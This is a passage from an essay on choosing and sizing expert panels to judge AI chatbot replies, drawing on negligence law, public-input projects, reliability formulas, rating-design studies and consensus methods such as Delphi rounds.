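Courts have long had to decide which professional opinions to respect when experts disagree about proper practice. Under the English Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, Lord Scarman explained that evidence that competent doctors consider a decision wrong does not prove negligence if an equally competent body of opinion considers it reasonable.

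A responsible body of experts can be very small. Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, a summary of a 1995 appeal, concerns a surgeon who performed an exploratory operation on a patient's spine without clear clinical signs of a compressed nerve root. The patient argued that the spinal surgeons who supported this were too few and too unrepresentative. The court disagreed, because whether experts form a responsible body depends on their reputation and expertise, not their number. Legal commentators estimate that the group included eleven surgeons out of roughly a thousand.

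Eleven surgeons are about 1% of a thousand, but they could be a much larger share of those who specialize in the spine. One issue in *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (Medical Law Reports, 1995) was whether spinal surgery had become a sub-specialty with its own standards. A developer faces the same choice in deciding whether a view about suicidal teenagers needs support among all psychiatrists or only among those who treat adolescents.

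In 1997 the House of Lords held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that is not reasonable or responsible, as isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* explains. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion with a logical basis. In *Bradfield-Kay v Cope* (2020), both sides accepted that other surgeons performed an operation the same way as the defendant, but the judge still examined whether the practice was logical.

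Pennsylvania gives more weight to how many experts support a treatment. Quimbee's *Jones v. Chidester* describes a 1992 case in which experts disagreed about whether a surgeon should have used a tourniquet. The trial judge asked the jury to consider whether a reputable and respected body of experts supported the surgeon. The state's Supreme Court instead required support from a "considerable number" of recognized and respected professionals, but declined to say how many that was.

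In Gala v. Hamilton, the same court decided that testimony could prove a school of thought exists even if no medical literature supports it. The court contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a dentist had injected alcohol near a nerve. The defense in that case relied on old texts, and neither of its experts had ever used the technique for that purpose, so the judges did not accept that a school existed. A developer could likewise ask whether any current practitioner follows a supposed school, whatever the textbooks contain.

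German exam law does not require an answer to have any supporters. According to Nagl, an examiner may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The rule only stops the examiner from marking the conclusion wrong, so a weakly argued answer can still earn fewer points than a strongly argued one.

| Rule | Support required | Check on the reasons |
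|---|---|---|
| England | A responsible body of professionals, even a small one | A judge can reject an opinion that has no logical basis |
| Pennsylvania | A considerable number of respected professionals | A jury decides whether the school is legitimate |
| German exams | None | The answer must be defensible and consistently argued |

These rules suggest a two-part test for adding a school to the developer's list. A competent group must support it, and its reasons must withstand scrutiny from outside the group. English law applies both parts most clearly. If several clinicians wanted every reply to a distressed user to contain only a crisis number, they would have to explain what happens to users who won't call, and someone outside their school would have to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

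A school of expert opinion that passes the Bolam test should be considered, but it should not be able to block a decision. The test protects a doctor who chose one of several acceptable treatments and leaves other doctors free to choose differently. An AI developer often has to pick a single default for everyone, so it still needs a way to choose among the schools that pass.

### Patients, users and the public

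English law also limits what professionals can decide alone. In *Sidaway v Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors* (1985), Lord Scarman argued in the House of Lords that professional opinion was relevant to which risks a doctor should disclose but should not settle the question. His was a minority view, but the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Whether a chatbot should disclose that it is not a clinician also depends partly on what people are entitled to know, and psychiatric training gives no one special authority on that question.

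Patients and other affected users also have knowledge that clinicians lack. Someone who has received a generic reply from a chatbot may remember whether it made them close the chat, which a psychiatrist can only guess. Clinicians mostly meet people who have sought care, and many chatbot users have not. Peer supporters, who use their own experience of illness to help others, may know people who avoid psychiatrists.

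Most users can't tell whether medical advice is correct, and they may prefer a soothing reply to one that gets them to a doctor. One former patient can't speak for all patients, and a panel drawn from the general public may include very few people who face the risk in question. If 5% of the public had recently had suicidal thoughts, a random panel of 1,000 would include about 50 of them, and the other 950 could outvote them. A developer that wants the judgment of people at risk should recruit them as a separate group and offer support to anyone who finds the material distressing.

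AI companies have tested public input mostly on general values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of their ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on language and math.

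OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, chance alone would give 50%. The model's earlier training on human preferences may also have increased agreement, whatever the specification required. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

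The explanations mattered as well as the rankings. A researcher who read the explanations for one conversation inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated analysis had missed. OpenAI added similar guidance to its specification later that year.

The participants advised OpenAI but made no decisions. The company chose the prompts, required participants to read English and decided on the changes in internal review. It adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

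Both projects show that a company can turn public opinion into specific guidance. Neither compared the public's judgments with clinicians' on the same high-risk replies, so they don't show which group would make a chatbot safer. A sensible approach is to leave factual questions to professionals and give affected users and the public a say on norms. For example, clinicians could identify which disclaimer policies are clinically defensible, and users could help choose among them.

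### Who is missing from the panel

A developer that pays its experts may get more favorable opinions than it would from others. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that money changed anyone's judgment. But experts who hope for another contract have a reason to avoid being difficult, even if they never say anything they don't believe.

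Not paying experts would create a different bias, because only people with spare time or strong feelings would volunteer. It is better to pay a fixed fee, have an outside organization handle recruitment and renewals, and publish the terms. The developer could also ask an independently funded group to rate a sample of the same answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. If the paid panel is consistently more lenient, its ratings need an explanation.

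Experts who oppose using chatbots for therapy or legal advice may decline to take part. Suppose a developer invites 100 psychiatrists, 30 refuse on principle, and 80% of the 70 who join approve a reply. The developer can truthfully report 80% approval, but only 56 of the 100 psychiatrists it invited approved the reply. It should also report how many refused and why. Opponents who do take part need a way to record that no reply would be acceptable, so that their objection to the product isn't mistaken for a low score for one reply.

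The panel can then help decide which reply is best if the chatbot answers, but this leaves open whether it should answer at all. Opponents may have the most useful evidence on that question, and a developer can interview them without asking them to rate anything.

Training in one country creates a bias that is harder to notice because all the panel's members may share it. A view with eleven supporters could count as responsible in England but might fall short of a "considerable number" in Pennsylvania. Nagl notes that even within Germany, grades in state law exams vary with the state where candidates sit them. OpenAI's clinicians have practiced in 60 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many came from each country or where they trained.

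A panel of American psychiatrists may agree that a chatbot should tell a suicidal user to call emergency services, without considering users in countries where attempted suicide is a crime. Local clinicians and people who have used local services should check such advice before a developer applies it in those countries.

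## Working out how many experts are needed

The right panel size depends on what the developer wants from the panel. Eleven psychiatrists could give fairly stable average scores to chatbot replies. But if the developer picked them at random, there would be a 31% chance that none belonged to a school of thought that includes 10% of the profession. For a question of fact, eleven might be more than enough or no better than three.

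### A stable average

Suppose a developer wants average scores that would hardly change if it hired another panel of the same kind. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula works because the real differences between replies stay the same as the panel grows, while the raters' individual errors partly cancel. The psychiatrists in the Stanford study had a pooled single-rater reliability of 0.269, so errors made up the other 0.731 of the variance. Averaging three raters' scores cuts the error variance to 0.731 / 3 = 0.244, so the average has a reliability of 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.244) = 0.525.

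The table applies the formula to two of the Stanford study's criteria and to two other panels. One is the group of law professors who graded the same contract law answers. The other comes from *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), in which three security experts labeled test material about web attacks.

| Ratings | One rater | Average of three | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
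|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, boundaries | 0.087 | 0.22 | 42 | 95 |
| Psychiatrists, all criteria pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 | 25 |
| Psychiatrists, active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 10 | 22 |
| Law professors, exam grades | 0.58 | 0.81 | 3 | 7 |
| Security experts, total score | 0.756 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the reliability of the averaged ratings from 0.80 to 0.90 always takes about 2.25 times as many raters. Improving the individual ratings can be much cheaper than adding raters. If clearer instructions raised single-rater reliability from 0.3 to 0.6, reaching 0.80 would take three raters instead of ten.

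For the law professors, the formula predicts 0.96 for the average of 17 graders, which matches the figure Nagl gives. This match is weak support if the original researchers calculated 0.96 with the same formula. The Stanford figure of 0.525 doesn't test the formula, because the standard equations for the single-rater and average ICC are algebraically linked by it. Researchers could test the formula by splitting a large panel at random into smaller ones and checking how closely their averages agree.

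The formula uses the reliability of a single rater, but published figures sometimes describe the average of several. In *CASTLE* (2026), ten experts rated the safety of AI answers to students, and the ICC was 0.87. If that is the reliability of one expert, two experts would be enough to reach 0.90. If it is the reliability of the average of all ten, one expert's reliability is 0.40, and reaching 0.90 would take 14 experts.

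### What the formula assumes

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters are drawn at random from one population and that their errors are equally large and independent. The researchers chose the Stanford psychiatrists for variety, not at random. If these psychiatrists disagree more than typical psychiatrists do, the estimates of 11 and 42 are too high.

Three raters also give a poor estimate of how much the members of a profession differ. The 95% confidence interval for the boundaries ICC runs from 0.051 to 0.123, so a reliability of 0.80 would require anywhere from 29 to 75 experts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a more extreme example from simulated data, in which three AI models scored the same texts. The estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

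The number of experts needed also depends on whether the developer needs absolute agreement or only consistency, as for a ranking. Kishore's simulated human raters each had a reliability of 0.69 for ranking texts, which falls to 0.62 when differences in strictness count as error.

The difference is much larger for the Stanford study's boundaries criterion, where Rater C was far stricter than the others. The variance between the three psychiatrists' average scores is about 0.82, and the total variance was probably between 1.1 and 1.5. Without the differences in strictness, one psychiatrist's reliability would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and about 10 to 16 psychiatrists, instead of 42, would be enough to reach 0.80. A developer that only needs a ranking on this criterion could use a much smaller panel.

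Kishore uses generalizability theory, which extends the same idea by separating several sources of error and predicting how much each would shrink under another design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to see where the variance comes from. The advice is about AI graders, but it suits human panels too. A pilot with eight or ten psychiatrists would give a much better estimate of r than the Stanford study's three.

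### A correct majority

A stable average can still be wrong. For questions of fact, a developer wants the panel's majority to be right. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that if members make their mistakes independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right when each member is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong when each is right less than half the time.

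If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other panels.

| Each rater is right | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 54% of the time | 56% | 61% | 79% |
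| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The middle row uses 54%, the accuracy that Rater A in the Stanford study attributed to psychiatrists who predict suicide risk. At that accuracy, a majority vote would need about 250 independent psychiatrists to be right 90% of the time. The bottom row could describe a reply with a subtle error that most of the profession overlooks, such as failing to mention an interaction between two drugs that only recent graduates learned about. Adding raters would then make the wrong verdict look better supported.

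If a reply contains a danger that each expert has a 40% chance of spotting, at least one of 11 experts will spot it 99.6% of the time, but a majority will reject the reply only 25% of the time. The panel is large enough to find the danger, but a majority vote usually overrules the experts who find it. However, if each expert also wrongly objects to 10% of safe replies, blocking every reply that anyone objects to would block 69% of the safe ones. A single objection is therefore a good reason to check a fact, but not to reject the reply automatically.

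### When experts share their errors

Psychiatrists who trained on the same textbooks will tend to make the same mistakes. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how much this reduces the value of a panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

At a correlation of 0.3, three experts are worth 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. The limit for a panel of any size is 1 / c, which is 3.33 here. Halving the correlation to 0.15 would make ten experts worth 4.3 independent ones, more than any panel could reach at 0.3. This supports the earlier advice to recruit from different training programs.

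The formula measures the precision of an average, but shared errors also limit majority votes. Suppose each expert is right 82.5% of the time on four out of five replies, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where the profession's training is misleading. Each expert is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the top row of the table, and the correlation between two experts' errors is about 0.3. A majority of three is right 76% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 80% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A thousand experts would still be right only 80% of the time, because the majority would get every ordinary reply right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

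The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. To estimate the actual correlation, a developer would need to have experts rate replies whose correct verdicts are known, then check how often pairs of experts misjudge the same reply. Ordinary ratings aren't enough, because when two experts agree, the developer can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong.

### Including every school of thought

On normative questions, a developer first needs to know which views exist. If a school of thought makes up a share p of the profession, the chance that n randomly chosen experts include none of its members is:

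(1 − p)^n

If 20% of psychiatrists belong to a school of thought, three psychiatrists chosen at random would include none of its members about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The table shows how many psychiatrists are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one member of a school.

| School's share of the profession | At least one member | At least two members |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
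| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

The right-hand column matters because a view that only one panel member holds may be a personal habit.

These numbers apply to one school at a time. If a profession had five schools of equal size, 14 random experts would have a 95% chance of including any particular school but only a 79% chance of including all five. A 95% chance of including all five would take 21 experts. With the invented shares from the previous section (60%, 30% and 10%), three random psychiatrists would have only an 11% chance of including one from each school.

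A developer that recruits for variety, as the Stanford researchers did, needs far fewer people. If pilot interviews have shown that some psychiatrists insist on disclaimers, the developer can invite two of them. The random-sample numbers are more useful for schools that nobody has thought of, because a recruiter can't search for a view without knowing it exists. In either case, the panel has to judge replies that the schools would rate differently. If fifty-nine psychiatrists rate only replies with disclaimers, the developer won't learn which of them would have objected to leaving the disclaimers out.

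Measuring a school's size takes more people than finding it. With a random sample and a 95% margin of error m, the number is:

n = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) / m²

For an evenly divided profession, it takes 97 experts to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points, and 385 to estimate it to within 5. The researchers' poll of over 100 psychiatrists found them almost equally split, but even a random sample of that size could hardly distinguish 50–50 from 60–40.

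### More raters or more replies

A developer comparing chatbots cares about each model's average performance, not the exact score of any one reply, and has to divide its budget between the number of replies (N) and the number of raters who judge each reply (K). Scoring school essays involves the same tradeoff. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), human scores had a reliability of 0.81 when each student wrote two essays and two raters scored them. Reliability rose further when students wrote more essays.

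If the same K raters judge all N replies, the uncertainty in a model's average score has three parts:

variance of the average = reply variance / N + rater variance / K + remaining variance / (N × K)

Reply variance measures how much the model's replies differ in quality, and rater variance measures how much the raters differ in strictness. Suppose reply variance is 0.4, rater variance is 0.1, the remaining variance is 0.5, and the developer can afford 1,000 ratings.

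| Raters | Replies | From replies | From raters | Remaining | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 0.0012 | 0.0333 | 0.0005 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 62 | 0.0065 | 0.0063 | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |

With three raters, almost all the uncertainty comes from which raters were chosen. Having them rate ten times as many replies would only reduce the standard error from 0.187 to 0.183. The best number of raters is the square root of (budget × rater variance / reply variance), or about 16 here.

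The result changes if different people judge each reply, because differences in their strictness then average out over all 1,000 ratings. How the developer divides the budget affects only the uncertainty from replies, so one rater per reply is best. A developer with thousands of crowd workers can come close to this, but one with a few psychiatrists can't.

Comparing two models also changes the calculation. If the same psychiatrists rate both, each psychiatrist's general strictness affects both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. But a psychiatrist who insists on disclaimers will mark down only the model that leaves them out, and rating more replies won't average that preference away.

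Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that one rating per item was best for ranking machine translation systems. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems, then simulated many smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings. Studies with one rating per item gave more repeatable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Having the same translator judge every system's version of a text also made rankings much more repeatable. For English to German, it roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would confirm the first study's significant differences.

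Riley and colleagues warn that the best split depends on whether raters or items cause more noise, and may differ for other tasks. Their translators had clear rules for marking errors and did this work regularly. Even so, two translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document, though their rankings were much closer across all the documents they shared. More documents would not have the same effect on psychiatrists who disagree in principle.

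### Why the measure matters

Several simulation studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion about raters. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, then simulated two AI models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings, and Model B's are slightly distorted. The studies then estimated how many items and raters are needed to show reliably that A is better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference by average error, the average distance between a model's score and the human mean.

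More items helped most when the researchers instead measured "wins", the share of items on which one model came closer to the human mean. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If a different set of raters changed A's error to 0.11, A would still win the item. Steadier scores would therefore rarely change which model wins, whereas another item would add a new comparison. Under average error, the change from 0.10 to 0.11 affects the final result, so having more raters to steady each score is more valuable.

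*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to ratings in categories. One of its datasets was DICES, in which 123 people with varied backgrounds rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. A total of 1,000 ratings, with one rater per conversation, was enough to compare the models by how often they matched the majority verdict. Only 500 were enough to compare them by how well they matched the full spread of opinion, but with 80 raters per conversation. One rating can suggest what most people think, but it can't show whether the group is split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

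In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work as showing that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. By their account, it also shows that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well.

That total is probably too low for a small expert panel. The 2024 and 2025 simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but a psychiatrist who is strict about one reply will probably be strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by following the same raters across conversations. The table shows the smallest budget needed to detect the difference in DICES when Model B gave random answers 20% of the time.

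| What the developer compares | Ignoring who gave each rating | Following the same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority verdict | 25,000 ratings, 20 per conversation | Not detected with 50,000 |
| Match with the spread of opinion | 1,000 ratings, 80 per conversation | 2,500 ratings, 100 per conversation |
| Wins | 2,500 ratings, 100 per conversation | 5,000 ratings, 100 per conversation |

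The researchers tested no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number may be higher. The first row also conflicts with the advice to use few raters when comparing models with the majority verdict. In the 2026 study, one rater per item was best for that purpose on social media comments, but not on DICES. A developer should simulate its own ratings before relying on a general rule.

The simulations also can't show whether the conversations cover enough situations. If each conversation gets 100 ratings, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. If a dangerous failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random set of ten has a less than 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take 299 conversations. This is the same calculation as for missing a school of thought, with conversations in place of experts.

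Three raters per item may be enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether an AI grader can replace a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a method for making that decision and recommends using at least 100 items. The method's results were stable with 3, 5, 7 and 10 ratings per item on six datasets with low human agreement, including DICES.

### The claim that numbers make no difference

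In the Stanford HAI article, Jafari says, "It doesn't matter how many experts you have – 3, 10, or 1,000", because averaging the views of experts who disagree does not produce the truth. Vasan, a co-author of the study, adds that mathematics can't seem to reconcile their views. The table shows what would change if a developer chose 3, 10, or 1,000 psychiatrists at random.

| | 3 experts | 10 experts | 1,000 experts |
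|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average, from the pooled ICC | 0.525 | 0.79 | 0.997 |
| Chance of missing a 10% school | 73% | 35% | Almost zero |
| Margin of error for an even split | Too wide to use | ±31 points | ±3 points |

Jafari is right about what an average means. If half of psychiatrists would rate a reply without a disclaimer 2 and the other half would rate it 4, a larger panel will estimate the average of 3 more precisely, but nobody on the panel thinks the reply deserves a 3. A reliability of 0.997 would only mean that another thousand psychiatrists would produce nearly the same average.

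But the remark is wrong if it means that panel size doesn't affect what a developer can learn. Three experts will probably miss a small school of thought and can't show how common any school is, while 1,000 can reveal small schools and show how common each one is. Jafari and colleagues make the narrower claim that larger pools of raters can't resolve the disagreement. This is true when the disagreement comes from differences in principle but, as noted earlier, not when it comes from inconsistency.

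### Choosing a number

A developer with several aims could combine a large, short survey with a small panel of regular raters. It could first ask about 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists to judge a dozen contested replies, which would take each perhaps an hour and would reveal most schools and their approximate sizes. It could then hire three psychiatrists from each of three schools to rate the full set of replies, and average the scores only within each school. If sharing a school raised single-rater reliability to 0.6, each group of three would reach 0.82. This would take nine regular raters, fewer than the 11 needed to reach 0.80 by averaging all psychiatrists together, and the developer could still see where the schools differ.

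The 0.6 is a guess, because nobody has measured how closely psychiatrists from the same school agree about chatbot replies. If the true figure were 0.4, each school would need six raters to reach 0.80.

| Aim | Formula | Example | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable average score with reliability R | R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) | Pooled r of 0.269, R of 0.80 or 0.90 | 11 or 25 |
| | | Boundaries r of 0.087, R of 0.80 or 0.90 | 42 or 95 |
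| Correct majority, independent errors | Probability that more than half are right | Each right 70% of the time, majority right 95% of the time | 15 |
| Precise average, shared errors | n / (1 + (n − 1)c) | Correlation of 0.3 | 10 are worth 2.7, and no number is worth more than 3.3 |
| 95% chance of including a school | log(0.05) / log(1 − p) | School with a 20%, 10% or 5% share | 14, 29 or 59 |
| School's share to within m | 1.96² × share × (1 − share) / m² | Even split, within 10 or 5 points | 97 or 385 |
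| One model's average score, same raters throughout | √(budget × rater variance / reply variance) | 1,000 ratings, variances of 0.1 and 0.4 | 16, each rating about 62 replies |

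## Collecting the judgments

The number of experts a developer needs depends on how reliable each expert's ratings are, which depends partly on how the developer collects them. The developer can ask experts to score answers on a rubric or to choose between two answers, and can have them work separately or let them confer. Each of these decisions changes how much disagreement the developer will find.

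### Rubric scores and pairwise choices

In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written legal work in both ways. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, and included rewriting a contract clause in a client's favor and drafting questions for a first client interview. Harvey also supplied a rubric for each task, written by legal experts, that awards points for what a good answer should contain and deducts them for faults such as invented facts.

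The true quality of a legal memo is unknown, so the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and generated 50 versions of each answer at each level. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, then either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods, using only one per task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

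| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that favored the higher level (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order on every task. Random orders would give an average correlation of 0.

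The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer, who picked the higher level only 66.9% of the time. Each pair of levels on each task received an average of 17 choices, and if 17 lawyers independently pick the higher level at that rate, their majority will pick it about 93% of the time. Pooling did little for the rubric scores, which favored the higher level only 54.2% of the time. A developer that can afford only one lawyer per answer should expect a gap closer to the 12.7 percentage points between those two rates.

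On about three quarters of the rubric criteria, answers from two different levels earned the same points. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and lower in 10.5%. The researchers checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that most concerned the six qualities, mainly completeness. An answer that covered the required points with weaker reasoning could therefore score nearly as well as a better one. Different rubrics might have separated the levels better.

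### The effect of length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair but had the model rewrite the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter before.

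The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If only length changed, and being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length had originally helped the excellent answers by half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. This is about 66% of their original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The remaining 7 points have a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2, so the lawyers may have detected little quality apart from length.

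Some of the 66% may not be bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. But after the change, the lawyers still chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time, even though the model had written it to a lower standard. A chatbot trained on such choices could learn to write longer answers that are no better.

The study also can't show whether comparing answers makes lawyers agree more, because there were so many versions that two lawyers almost never judged the same pair. On the same task, a lawyer chose the same level as the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and any two lawyers chose the same level 55.3% of the time. Two lawyers who each independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time would match 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557), so these lawyers seem to have shared little beyond a general tendency to pick the higher level.

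More experience didn't make lawyers more likely to pick the higher level. Those with four to seven years in practice picked it in 74.3% of their choices, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less impressed by length or valued something the prompts did not vary.

### The case for rubrics

Nagl considers pairwise comparison the strongest rival to rubrics for ranking answers, but still recommends rubrics for grading. Because a rubric sets the standard in advance, someone who objects to a score can point to a criterion and argue that the answer met it, and an auditor can check whether the rater applied it the same way elsewhere. A bare preference provides no stated criterion to check or contest, and no grade that would still hold if the other answers changed.

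Nagl adds that the answers in the lawyers' test were better or worse on all six qualities at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics can capture those differences. When Yang and colleagues generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, comparison still did better, but only AI graders judged those answers.

Safety work often requires a verdict on a single answer. Comparing answers doesn't provide one, and it can hide differences in how strict the experts are. *SmartPlus*, a paper on an eye disease of premature infants, attributes specialists' disagreement mainly to their different cut-points between levels of severity. These specialists could rank every image in the same order and still disagree about which infants need treatment.

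The Stanford psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers could have gone unnoticed in the same way. Rater C gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries, so in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs (0.92²), both replies would have had a 2. Rater C would have chosen between them on other grounds, and researchers would have learned nothing about disclaimers from the choice.

A developer can combine the two methods by asking experts which reply is better, whether the better one is acceptable, and which criterion decided their choice. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rubric could guide comparisons instead of producing scores. Nagl points out that comparisons in which experts give a reason for each criterion remain untested.

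### Practicing together and rating alone

A calibration session, held before the real ratings begin, helps raters use a rubric in the same way. It usually has four steps.

1. The raters read the rubric together and discuss what each level means.
2. They rate a few practice answers alone.
3. They compare their scores and explain the differences.
4. The organizers clarify any wording that caused confusion, and keep the practice answers out of the main set.

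Each rater then works alone because, as Nagl reports, graders drift toward a grade they have already seen. The organizers give everyone the same answers in a different random order, hide which model wrote them, and lock the ratings before anyone discusses them. Organizers of high-stakes exams also mix in answers with known scores to catch graders who become stricter or more lenient over time.

### Delphi rounds and adjudication

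After the experts have submitted their independent ratings, they can exchange reasons. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets them do this without meeting.

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same answers. Each expert rates them alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The coordinator returns the results without names, so that each expert can see the spread of ratings and everyone's reasons.
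3. The experts rate the answers again. They may keep their ratings, and those far from the rest explain why.
4. The coordinator repeats the process until the ratings stop changing or the panel reaches a limit set in advance.

Ratings can stop changing while the panel is still split, in which case the coordinator should report the split.

In face-to-face adjudication, the experts talk directly and try to agree on one label. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used both live and online sessions to label photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

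1. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone on a five-step scale.
2. The researchers picked out every photograph on which the grades differed at all.
3. The specialists reviewed and discussed those photographs.
4. They continued until all three agreed on a grade.

Another option is to let a senior expert decide. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists examined 792 skin lesions and agreed unanimously on 53.5% of them. The most experienced pathologist decided the 9.1% that had no majority. This is quick, but on a normative question it would let one person's school of thought decide the most disputed cases.

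### When discussion corrects errors

Working alone, each retina specialist detected only 74–82% of the photographs that the group's final consensus graded as showing at least moderate disease. A majority vote of their original grades detected 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion. Dust spots that resembled disease were a common source of disagreement.

Discussion also revealed that some specialists had recommended referral for fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the center of the retina, although the protocol specified one. (The disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) The specialists then reassessed all the photographs concerned. But their consensus served as the answer key, so the detection figures can't show that the consensus was right.

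Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, ran a better test by having two separate panels label the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Three radiologists on each panel first read each image alone. They then took turns relabeling the disputed images and commenting on them online, without knowing one another's names. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels.

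| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds, but discussion made the panels agree substantially more with each other on only two of the six findings. Discussion helped with fractures because a radiologist who had missed a broken rib could see it once a colleague pointed it out. It worked just as well to skip discussion and count a fracture as present whenever any of the three radiologists reported one, which gave an alpha of 0.75.

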